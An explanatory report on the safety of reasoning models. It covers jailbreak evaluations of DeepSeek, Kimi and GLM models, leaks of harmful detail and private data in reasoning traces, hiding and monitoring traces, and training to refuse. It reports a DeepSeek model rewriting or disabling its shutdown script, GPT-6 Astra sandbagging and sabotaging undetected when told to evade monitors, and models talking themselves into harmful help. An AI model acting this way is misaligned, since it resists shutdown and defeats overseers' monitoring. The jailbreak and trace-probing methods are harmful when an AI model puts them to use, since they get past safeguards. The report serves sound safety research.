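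The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

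In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) adds that in tests with public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. She reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI therefore compared DeepSeek's models without their risk control system to at least some American models that ran on their developers' servers.

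The 94% figure is close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek reported for R1 alone. It is therefore a fair estimate for someone who downloads R1-0528, but not for someone who uses DeepSeek's website. Filters may not explain the whole gap, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, and if CAISI included it in the jailbreak test, it must have resisted public jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's models did.

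CAISI evaluated Chinese models under a presidential plan, and the Commerce Secretary introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". Both are reasons to read the framing with care, but the jailbreak figures are hard to dismiss because DeepSeek's own are so similar.

### FAR.AI's attack on V4-Pro

CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese reasoning models did not cover safeguards. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, covers the capability, political censorship and popularity of Moonshot AI's model. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, covers capability and cost. It places V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

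Ten days later FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a test of V4-Pro's safeguards. The team asked the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused every direct request. The team then tried three attacks on the safeguards that needed little skill and 15 minutes to two and a half hours of an attacker's time. These attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

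One of the jailbreaks used a weakness that was already public for V4-Pro's predecessor and that DeepSeek had not fixed. The jailbroken model also kept almost all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas some jailbreaks make a model's answers so poor that they are barely useful.

DeepSeek made progress on direct requests. R1 gave harmful responses to almost half of the HarmBench requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, while V4-Pro gave none to FAR.AI's direct requests. The two sets of requests differ, but such a large change probably reflects better refusal training. There is no sign of similar progress under attack, so testing V4-Pro only with direct requests would overstate its safety.

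Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official API, which DeepSeek controlled, and any filter it had stopped almost none of them. This result is hard to reconcile with the 4.3% that DeepSeek reported for R1 with risk control. DeepSeek may not have applied that system to the V4-Pro API, or the system may have failed against attacks that Struppek's team chose for their effectiveness. The topics also differed, because DeepSeek's test included many questions about prejudice and ethics. The results don't show which explanation is right.

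DeepSeek can't patch copies of the model that people have already downloaded, so the team presents the unrepaired weakness as a danger of open weights. But DeepSeek could have added a filter to its own API at any time, as it had done for its services with R1. The failure on the API is therefore better evidence of how the company ran its service than of the danger of publishing weights.

### Later Chinese models

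In July 2026 CAISI evaluated safeguards again, this time on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on its own servers from downloaded weights, with no added filters. It tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus with the safeguards that the public gets. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own APIs might give different results.

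GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit and had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models, which included DeepSeek V4.

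Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced a similar result on cyberattacks the same month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so the results compare the models' capabilities, not their protections.

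The gap between direct requests and attacks appeared again in November, in a different company's model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% of requests under attack, almost the same figures as for V4-Pro six months earlier.

In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down, and it followed deceptive instructions during long tasks. These are failures of control over the model, and a model without them could still help a user plan a crime.

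### What open weights change

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes in a review of policy on open-weight models. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and modified every one to bypass its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. CAISI's jailbreak tests of such models use only prompts, so it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse them.

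The danger grows as open models catch up. If V4-Pro was eight months behind the best American models, filters on those models could keep attackers from getting a given level of general capability for about eight months, until they could download a similar model. The delay may be longer for some dangerous skills. Kimi K3, for example, was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks.

Closed models can have the same problem. *Illusory Safety* (2025), an earlier FAR.AI study, used further training to attack GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose developers offered training as a paid service, and a small model derived from R1. All four were vulnerable, but a company that sells training can screen its customers' data or withdraw the service. The weakness isn't specific to Chinese models. Cisco found "profound susceptibility" to manipulation in a group of open-weight models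 that included ones from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’*.

One argument for open weights is that outsiders can inspect and improve a model. Because DeepSeek's weights were public, CAISI could run the models on its own servers with its own settings. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. DeepSeek has also made its filter fairly easy to copy. It published the full instructions that V3 uses to review answers, V3 is free to download, and the company advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar filter.

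These improvements mostly help people who want a safe model. A bank that runs R1 for its customers has good reason to install a filter or switch to a safer version, but a person planning a poisoning can download the original. Both sides can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether to publish the weights. Good filters on popular services probably prevent a large share of the harm from small crimes, because those offenders mostly use whichever chatbot is at hand. The filters do much less against a skilled group seeking a biological weapon, which would have the motive and the means to run a model privately.

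Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Regulation has so far added little pressure. The Stanford researcher Graham Webster says in TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

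DeepSeek set out its position on 3 December 2026 in a 12-page policy on systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will continue to release open weights because it says openness speeds up research, supports the economy and lets outsiders examine how its models behave. But it will now decide separately whether to approve a model for its hosted service and whether to approve it for download. Before publishing weights, it will compare the model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models.

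The comparison with existing downloads presumably rests on the idea that a new release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available. There is some sense in this, but it could also let risk build up as each developer uses the last release to justify the next. The separate approvals are easier to defend. Shortly before the policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. People who download the weights would learn very little about their model from an approval based on the 12% figure.

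## What visible reasoning traces reveal

A reasoning trace can reveal harmful detail that the final answer withholds. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, about 23% of R1's responses had a safe final answer but unsafe reasoning. A trace can also show how the model decides what to refuse, which helps anyone trying to change that decision. And it can repeat private data from the model's instructions or files, even when nobody has asked for anything dangerous. A remedy for one of these leaks may do nothing for the others.

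### Harmful detail behind a safe answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, scored traces and answers separately for two open-weight models, R1 and R1-70b. DeepSeek made R1-70b by distillation, which meant training Meta's Llama 3.3 model on R1's outputs.

Zhou's team used four sets of harmful requests. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Two cybersecurity sets cover 377 attack techniques and 500 misuses of a tool that runs code. WildGuard has 810 jailbreak prompts. The team extracted the text between the markers that open and close the reasoning, and GPT-4o judged it using the same instructions as for the answers. On the first three sets, a text counted as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the request.

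| Test | R1, safe answers | R1, safe traces | R1-70b, safe answers | R1-70b, safe traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Cyberattack techniques | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Code misuse | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

The traces were less safe in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 14 points. The gap also sets a minimum for the share of responses with a safe answer and an unsafe trace:

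safe answer with unsafe trace ≥ safe answers − safe traces

For R1 under jailbreaks, this is 33.2 − 18.9 = 14.3% of all responses, or 43% of responses with safe answers. On AIR-Bench, it is 6% of responses with safe answers. A refusal from R1 was therefore much less reassuring after a jailbreak attempt than after a direct request.

These leaks vary in seriousness. In some traces, R1 generated real help and turned to refusing only at the end. In others, it identified the risk early and included some general information while working out a safer response. The published rates count both kinds, but only the first would help a criminal much.

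### R1 compared with its relatives and o3-mini

The study's three other findings concern final answers. For these, Zhou and colleagues added OpenAI's o3-mini and the non-reasoning relatives of the two R1 models, V3 and Llama 3.3. They also tested models on 200 simulated phishing conversations and 251 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to override the model's real ones.

| | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
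|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, AIR-Bench | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Safe, cyberattack techniques | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Safe, code misuse | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Safe, phishing | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Attack success, jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| Attack success, prompt injection | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% | 15.5% |

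The R1 models were far less safe than o3-mini, though more than half of the jailbreaks still worked on o3-mini. The team couldn't see all of o3-mini's safeguards, so filters around the model may explain part of the gap. o3-mini refused harmless requests only slightly more often, declining 18 of 250, while R1 fully or partly declined 10.

Distillation generally made Llama 3.3 less safe, but the distilled model, R1-70b, resisted more jailbreak attacks than the original. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that distillation reduced safety in every test. R1's results were also mixed compared with V3's. It did better on AIR-Bench and jailbreaks but worse on both cybersecurity test sets.

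Third, when reasoning models did give unsafe answers, those answers were more useful to the person asking. The team scored answers to AIR-Bench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, using two models trained to predict how helpful people would find a text. The reasoning models scored higher overall. R1 also scored 2.89 out of 5 for phishing skill, compared with 2.17 for V3. The reasoning models' answers were more detailed and better structured, which may raise their helpfulness scores even when the extra material would be of little practical use.

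### The Dangerous Reasoning Challenge

Zhou's team looked for harmful traces in responses to fixed prompts. In 2025 Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, invited people to elicit them from models. Croft writes in *Inside the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* that "hundreds" of people took part, but gives no exact number. They made 64,844 submissions against eight anonymised models, of which 4,389 (just under 7%) succeeded.

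A submission could count as a break if the trace contained a harmful plan, even when the visible answer refused. The attack had to work in every test case for a given behaviour, so a single lucky run didn't count, and a panel of judges scored the results. The scenarios ranged from biological threats and cyberattacks to finance, infrastructure and mental health, but Croft gives no success rates by model or domain. The closest evidence is a remark from one of the winners, who found that the model they thought smartest was the easiest to break fully because it followed instructions best.

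The 7% isn't comparable with the rates Zhou's team found. Many contestants could write or alter the model's system prompt, which a dishonest company might do but an ordinary customer could not. They could also read the traces and the judges' criteria, and anyone who failed could keep trying. The contest is better evidence that people can deliberately get a model to combine harmful reasoning with a clean answer than of how often this happens.

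### Traces from newer models

Two 2026 studies suggest that the gap between trace and answer persists but is usually small. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two AI judges rated every trace and answer on twenty safety principles, from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most severe violation.

Traces had worse average ratings than answers for all 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gap, 0.028 points, which is equivalent to about half a point on one of the twenty principles per prompt. Averages can hide rare but serious cases, but most of those came from three small open-weight models, two distilled from R1. For the two Claude models, the judges may have read summaries, because Anthropic's API no longer returned full traces for that generation. The study is therefore weak evidence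 about how much harmful detail the leading commercial models write in reasoning that outsiders cannot see.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rated 46% of traces and 45% of answers unsafe in a collection of 5,000 responses. Two of the four models had their refusals deliberately removed, which made them less likely to follow a harmful trace with a safe answer, so the similar rates don't mean that the problem has gone away.

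### How a model decides what to refuse

A trace can help an attacker even if it contains no dangerous information. Zhou and colleagues noticed that R1's trace usually determined whether it refused. The model declined if it considered safety and judged the request harmful, and otherwise it answered. Non-reasoning models mostly refused at once, without written explanation.

Someone who reads a trace explaining a refusal learns which rule or detail led to it, and so what to change in the next attempt. The jailbreak that Kuo and colleagues presented alongside Malicious-Educator used reasoning that the services displayed. A filter for harmful content would not block this leak, because a discussion of why a request breaks the rules does not look harmful.

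Visible reasoning traces are also useful to researchers. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by four older open-weight models. Its 16 labels describe what each sentence does, such as noting a risk, citing a rule, assuming that the user means well or breaking a harmful task into steps. People labelled a small part of the collection, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the rest.

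In the traces, 8.5% of sentences resisted the request and 69% moved towards harm. The team kept only traces that an earlier project had rated at least partly harmful, so these shares don't describe the models' usual behaviour. But they show that caution was often present in traces that went wrong, including cases where a model reasoned its way into complying. A sentence noting that something is illegal may, depending on context, lead to a refusal or serve as a disclaimer before the model helps anyway. Seeing where the reasoning turned towards harm gives a developer a better idea of what to fix than the harmful answer alone.

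### Private data in traces

Many companies now give models access to calendars, customer files or medical records. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as personal assistants. In the main test, each prompt contained an invented person's profile and asked whether the assistant should share one item from it in a given situation. The person's age, for example, may be appropriate to share with a doctor but not with a restaurant taking a booking. Combining 20 profiles, 26 items and 8 situations produced 4,160 prompts.

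The instructions told the reasoning models to replace private data in their traces with placeholders. Most did so in fewer than 1% of traces, and R1 had the highest rate, at about 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real piece of private data. When the researchers examined 100 leaking traces by hand, about three quarters of the leaks were simple recall, in which the model wrote down the value while considering whether to share it.

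Green's team forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) instead of 175. The answers' privacy score improved by about 10 points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. The models also became less likely to share items they should have shared.

Reasoning also appeared in the final answer about 5.6% of the time on average, even without an attack. Replacing private data in the trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer improved privacy by 3 points but reduced usefulness by 8.

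Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, found the same problem with other people's records. The models acted as assistants for organisations such as hospitals and tax offices, with instructions that included three invented records and a rule against giving a logged-in user anyone else's data. In four families of open-weight models, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected data only in the trace. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

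Reasoning reduced privacy leaks from Qwen3 8B only if the organisation hid the trace. Without reasoning, 55% of its replies leaked data. With reasoning, 42% of its answers did, but the figure rose to 65% when the trace was counted as well. For Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, reasoning increased leaks from 69% to 79% in the answers alone and to 87% with the trace included.

Even a hidden trace can affect what an outsider learns. Qwen3 32B declined a question about mental health for 75% of the people whose records listed a psychiatric diagnosis and for 25% of those whose records didn't. It checked the record before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal was evidence that the record listed a diagnosis.

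### What the developers show

Hiding a trace is technically simple. The software developer Ronacher explains that the model produces its reasoning and its answer as ordinary text in one response, with markers between them. Software uses the markers to separate the two, so the company can choose what the user sees.

| Developer | What users of its API get | Access to the full trace |
|---|---|---|
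| OpenAI, hosted models | A summary on request | None |
| OpenAI, open-weight gpt-oss | The full trace | Anyone |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | Nothing by default, a summary on request | By enterprise agreement |
| Google, Gemini | A summary on request | Not for ordinary users |
| DeepSeek | The full trace | Anyone |

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that host the open-weight model on how to return its raw reasoning, but says OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now. Those models can return summaries of their reasoning, but not always reliably. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply confirms that short summaries were coming back empty on several models.

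Anthropic has steadily restricted access to its models' reasoning. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the rest. From Claude 5 on, Anthropic omits even the summary unless the customer asks for it. The encrypted copy lets the model pick up its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. For some accounts, Anthropic now rejects a request if the customer has altered earlier parts of the conversation.

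The software engineer Goedecke notes that DeepSeek's API returns the reasoning trace word for word. Hiding the trace would achieve little, since anyone can run the published weights and read it.

The companies that hide traces give few details about why. Anthropic's *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, the Korean edition of its guide to extended thinking, says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", which could cover several of the leaks described here as well as copying. OpenAI was more direct when it introduced o1 in September 2024, listing competitive advantage among its reasons, along with the user's experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. The commercial concern is real, because competitors can use traces to train their own models in how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. R1-70b, for example, learned to reason from another model's outputs.

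Companies have both commercial and safety reasons to hide reasoning traces, so the decision to hide them doesn't reveal how much weight a company gives to either. Hiding the traces also doesn't fully protect them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering hidden reasoning from commercial services.

### Monitoring a trace that users can't see

Hiding traces makes outside checks much harder. Green's team tested only open-weight models, partly because many commercial services don't return raw reasoning. Customers also lose evidence. When the blogger McCanna searched the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for the reasoning behind its actions, he found only a long encrypted signature. He warns readers to consider this before promising anyone an audit trail. A summary is a poor replacement because another model may have written it and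 outsiders can't compare it with the original.

Developers could instead train models to keep harmful material out of their traces, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* argues that this training may make a model harder to monitor. The model could learn to leave out the incriminating parts and behave just as badly. This is probably the best safety argument for hiding traces. If users never see the reasoning, the company can leave it uncensored and have its own monitors read it.

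There is good evidence that such monitors can work. OpenAI compared ways of overseeing models in 24 test environments and found that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. This requires the trace to play some part in producing the answer, which *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested directly. Its experiments inserted hints into the traces of R1 and two Qwen models to steer them away from something they normally included in over 99% of answers. With the hints, R1 included it in 26% or 44% of answers, depending on the kind of hint, and the Qwen models did so in fewer than 15%. The models didn't acknowledge the hints' influence, so asking a model to explain its answer is no substitute for reading the trace.

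The Dangerous Reasoning Challenge provides evidence both for and against monitoring reasoning traces to catch harmful answers. Croft reports that contestants found it hard to make models plan in any depth without writing the plan down. Many successful attacks described the intended harm openly in the trace, where a monitor could have found it. But with detailed enough instructions, contestants could also get harmless reasoning followed by a harmful answer. Li and colleagues found examples of this outside a contest, so a monitor that reads only the trace will miss some harmful answers.

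Most existing safety filters are also less accurate on traces than on final answers. Wu and colleagues tested 18 filters with a score that combines how much unsafe text a filter catches with how rarely it raises a false alarm, and 14 scored lower on traces. The best filter dropped only slightly, from 86.1 to 84.3 out of 100, but Meta's LlamaGuard-4 fell from 62.9 to 50.7. A company therefore can't assume that its output filter will work as well on reasoning traces.

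More worryingly, traces may become less informative as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model controlled its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a system card passage quoted in Gizmodo.

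These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In the company's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI found no sign of coded messages in Astra's reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) therefore summarizes that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. But the evidence that a model behaves well comes partly from monitoring it, and that evidence is weaker if the model is better at controlling what its monitors see.

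Most of this research is about models that misbehave without being asked to, so it applies only partly to users who ask for help with a crime. The final answer must contain the harmful content to be useful to such a user, so a check on the answer may catch it even when the trace contains little. Reading the trace helps most when the answer looks harmless but has a harmful purpose, as with code that contains a deliberate flaw.

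It is unclear how long developers will have readable traces to monitor. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same network layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself, since other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. One of these experts, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable, arguing that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not.

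## Whether reasoning strengthens or weakens refusals

Zhou and colleagues observed that R1's reasoning usually determined whether it refused a harmful request. Reasoning could make a model safer or less safe. A model that reasons can recall its developer's rules and detect a harmful request hidden in a strange prompt. It can also come up with an innocent purpose for the request, and if it helps, its answer may be more useful to a criminal. Researchers have found good evidence of both effects. Which one is larger seems to depend mostly on how the developer trained the model and on whether the request is plain or disguised.

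### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a training method called deliberative alignment for o1 and its other reasoning models. Developers had previously used written safety rules mainly to decide which training examples were good. The model saw the examples but not the rules, so it had to work out the rules for itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its models the text of the rules instead:

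1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model a set of safety-related prompts, along with the rules that apply to each one, so that the traces discuss those rules. A separate scoring model, which also has the rules, filters out poor responses.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model from step 1 to imitate the remaining traces and answers. The model must now recall the rules from memory.
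4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards responses that follow the rules.

OpenAI can produce this training data cheaply because nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. In the company's example, a user encodes a request for help hiding payments from the police. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the relevant policy and refuses.

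OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from the other three models in its safety training as well as its reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Several teams have since published attacks that interfere with the reasoning process, and some of them have defeated most of o1's protection.

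OpenAI has since changed its safety training. All the GPT-5 models use "safe-completions", which focuses more on keeping the answer within the rules than on deciding whether to refuse. GPT-5.2 kept largely the same approach, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the refusal rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits the increase to new training techniques. Both models reason before they answer, so better training can greatly improve a reasoning model's refusals.

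### Does more thinking time help?

OpenAI also tested whether longer reasoning helps a model resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training either model against any of the attacks.

Many of their tests had a clear right answer. In one, the attacker inserted text into an arithmetic problem to make the model answer 42. The attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The team also combined 60 requests that broke OpenAI's rules with 35 known jailbreaks and looked at the worst tenth of the responses to each request, which approximates an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best. The models almost always resisted these better with more reasoning too.

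Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five reasoning settings, without knowing which one they faced. They tried to get erotic, illicit, extremist or self-harm content that broke the rules, and collected 20 successful prompts at each setting. The researchers tested each setting on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

| Reasoning setting | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
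| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other settings | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the longest reasoning setting as at the shortest, but the three settings in between were nearly the same. Even 23 attempts isn't many for a determined person. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit of longer reasoning somewhat, because each setting faced different prompts. The shortest setting faced prompts that had already beaten longer reasoning, while the longest faced prompts that had only beaten shorter reasoning.

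Longer reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Zaremba's team gave an automated attacker up to 25 attempts to get information relevant to a harmful request. The attacker often rephrased the request as a neutral question with no sign of bad intent, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned. The attacker was a small reasoning model, and other researchers have also used reasoning models to jailbreak other models.

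The researchers blame the grader, which compared each answer with the original harmful request and so could mark it as harmful even if it broke none of OpenAI's rules. This explanation is reasonable, but it also shows the limits of reasoning as a safeguard, because many questions about crime are dual-use and a model can't find out who is asking by thinking longer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies the law but doesn't write it. On this view, extra time helps the judge apply a clear law correctly but doesn't fix its loopholes.

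Two later studies suggest that the benefit depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also helped smaller open-weight models, including Qwen3 and a version of R1, but consistently made them easier to attack if attackers could access the reasoning steps. This is another argument for hiding those steps, though the researchers warn that doing so doesn't remove the danger entirely. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, so a developer can't count on it to make up for weak safety training.

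### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

The best evidence that reasoning can weaken refusals comes from models that learned to reason without safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models included two distilled from R1, one from Microsoft, one from Nvidia and three from an academic project called s1.1. Each started as an ordinary model that refused harmful requests, and its developers then trained it to reason, mostly on mathematics, science or code.

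Yong and Bach gave each model the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%.

The traces often contained an excuse for helping. When a user asked for a plan to steal credit card details from shop customers, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though the user had not said so. In other traces, models treated a request as hypothetical, educational or fictional, or suggested that the act might be legal in the user's country. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of false context that a human attacker would otherwise have to invent.

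To count these cases, the researchers had GPT-5 pick out sentences in each trace where the model acknowledged that a request was harmful but gave a reason to help anyway, which they call self-jailbreaking. They checked GPT-5's results against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. GPT-5 was right in 93.9% of the traces it flagged, and it found 93.0% of the traces that contained self-jailbreaking. It was slightly less accurate at picking out the exact sentences.

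A response counted as self-jailbreaking if its trace contained at least one such sentence and its answer was harmful. These responses made up between 20% and 60% of each model's harmful answers, so something else must explain a large share of them for most of the models. The threshold for harm was also low. GPT-5 scored answers from 1 to 5, and a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail scored 2, which counted as harmful.

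Still, the models could usually identify harmful requests. They acknowledged the harm or illegality in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases. When Yong and Bach directly asked three of the reasoning models whether the prompts were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

The model might have made the same decision without the excuse in its trace. To test this, the researchers regenerated the self-jailbreaking sentence in 102 cases until it no longer contained an excuse, keeping the earlier reasoning the same. They used the model's internal activations to score its willingness to comply and how harmful it considered the request. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacements barely changed either. The excuses therefore seem to push the model towards helping.

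### A repair with 50 examples

Yong and Bach repaired one of the models, s1.1-7B, by retraining it from the beginning on the 1,000 reasoning problems its developers had used, plus 50 examples of safe reasoning. They drew the 50 at random from a public collection of 1,000 introduced in *STAR-1* (2025) and based on deliberative alignment. *STAR-1* used the published policies of leading AI companies to write rules for eight categories of harm, and each example contains reasoning about those rules, followed by an answer.

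| Harmful answers | s1.1-7B | After the repair | Llama-based model | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Varied jailbreaks | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The repaired s1.1-7B did as well as before on mathematics and science questions. It was much less secure against jailbreaks than against direct requests, which is unsurprising because the 50 examples included no jailbreaks. Using all 1,000 examples on the Llama-based model lowered its rate on varied jailbreaks only slightly further, to 21.4%. The main evaluation didn't measure over-refusal, so the repair may have made the model more cautious with harmless requests.

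About 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences. In these responses, the reasoning included an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. Such an excuse is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the answer will be harmful.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the cause. Both the reasoning models and the ordinary models in the study identified harmful intent almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models went on to give highly harmful answers. The team argues that training on mathematics and code teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it without deciding whether it should.

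Telling the models to consider the user's intent first wasn't enough. One model, when asked for a sexist email about a colleague, called the request unethical but wrote the email because the user had asked for it. The team had more success when it trained models on about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with a short assessment of harm before each solution. The retrained models used far less text per request than models trained on the full STAR-1 collection. A check at the right point in the reasoning helped, even though it was short.

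In these studies, the lack of safety examples in training, rather than reasoning itself, seems to have weakened refusals. Reasoning training without such examples made models refuse much less often, but adding a few dozen of the right kind restored most refusals. The results don't transfer directly to the leading commercial models, because OpenAI has trained its models to reason about safety since o1, and other large developers presumably include safety examples in their reasoning training too.

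### The same model with reasoning on and off

Yong and Bach compared models before and after additional training, so their main results combine the effect of that training with the effect of reasoning before answering. Some models let users switch reasoning on and off, which allows a cleaner test because the weights stay the same.

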